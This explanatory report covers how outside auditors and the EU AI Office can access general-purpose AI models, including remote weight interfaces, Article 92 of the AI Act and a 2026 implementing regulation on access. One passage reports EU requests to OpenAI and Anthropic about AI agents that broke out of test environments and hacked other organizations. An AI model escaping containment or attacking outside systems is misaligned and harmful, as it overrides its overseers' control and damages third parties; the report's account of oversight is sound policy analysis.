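Companies worry that auditors might leak a model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run calculations on the weights through a remote interface that doesn't allow copying. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real one. Such an interface is tricky to design because some seemingly harmless outputs are enough to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations but considered them unfeasible in 2025, so most of their proposals concern remote ones.

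### What the European Commission can demand

Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much access to give. In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act now lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

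The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A request has to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The AI Office can choose to talk to the provider first about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lists the access the Commission may request when it evaluates a model. This may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can see. The list doesn't mention training data, although employee-level access might cover it. The Commission can request only the access that suits the purpose of each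 evaluation.

Several of the rules address problems that outside testers have had. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds, which matters to an auditor with tens of thousands of test cases. If necessary, the Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare for them. Access to the hosting computers could help establish which model customers get.

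The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must first consider their ties to providers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

These powers are much broader than an ordinary customer's, but they don't include a general right to check accuracy. A hospital that doubts a supplier's figures can't use Article 92. The Commission would need to connect its evaluation to an obligation under the Act or to a serious risk. Like any other auditor, it would also need fresh cases and their correct answers.

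The AI Office has held its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so at least in this case it had not yet used its power to demand access to a model.

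The law's reach is also unsettled. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during internal testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply even to models that companies never release. If so, the Commission could examine models that no customer can query.
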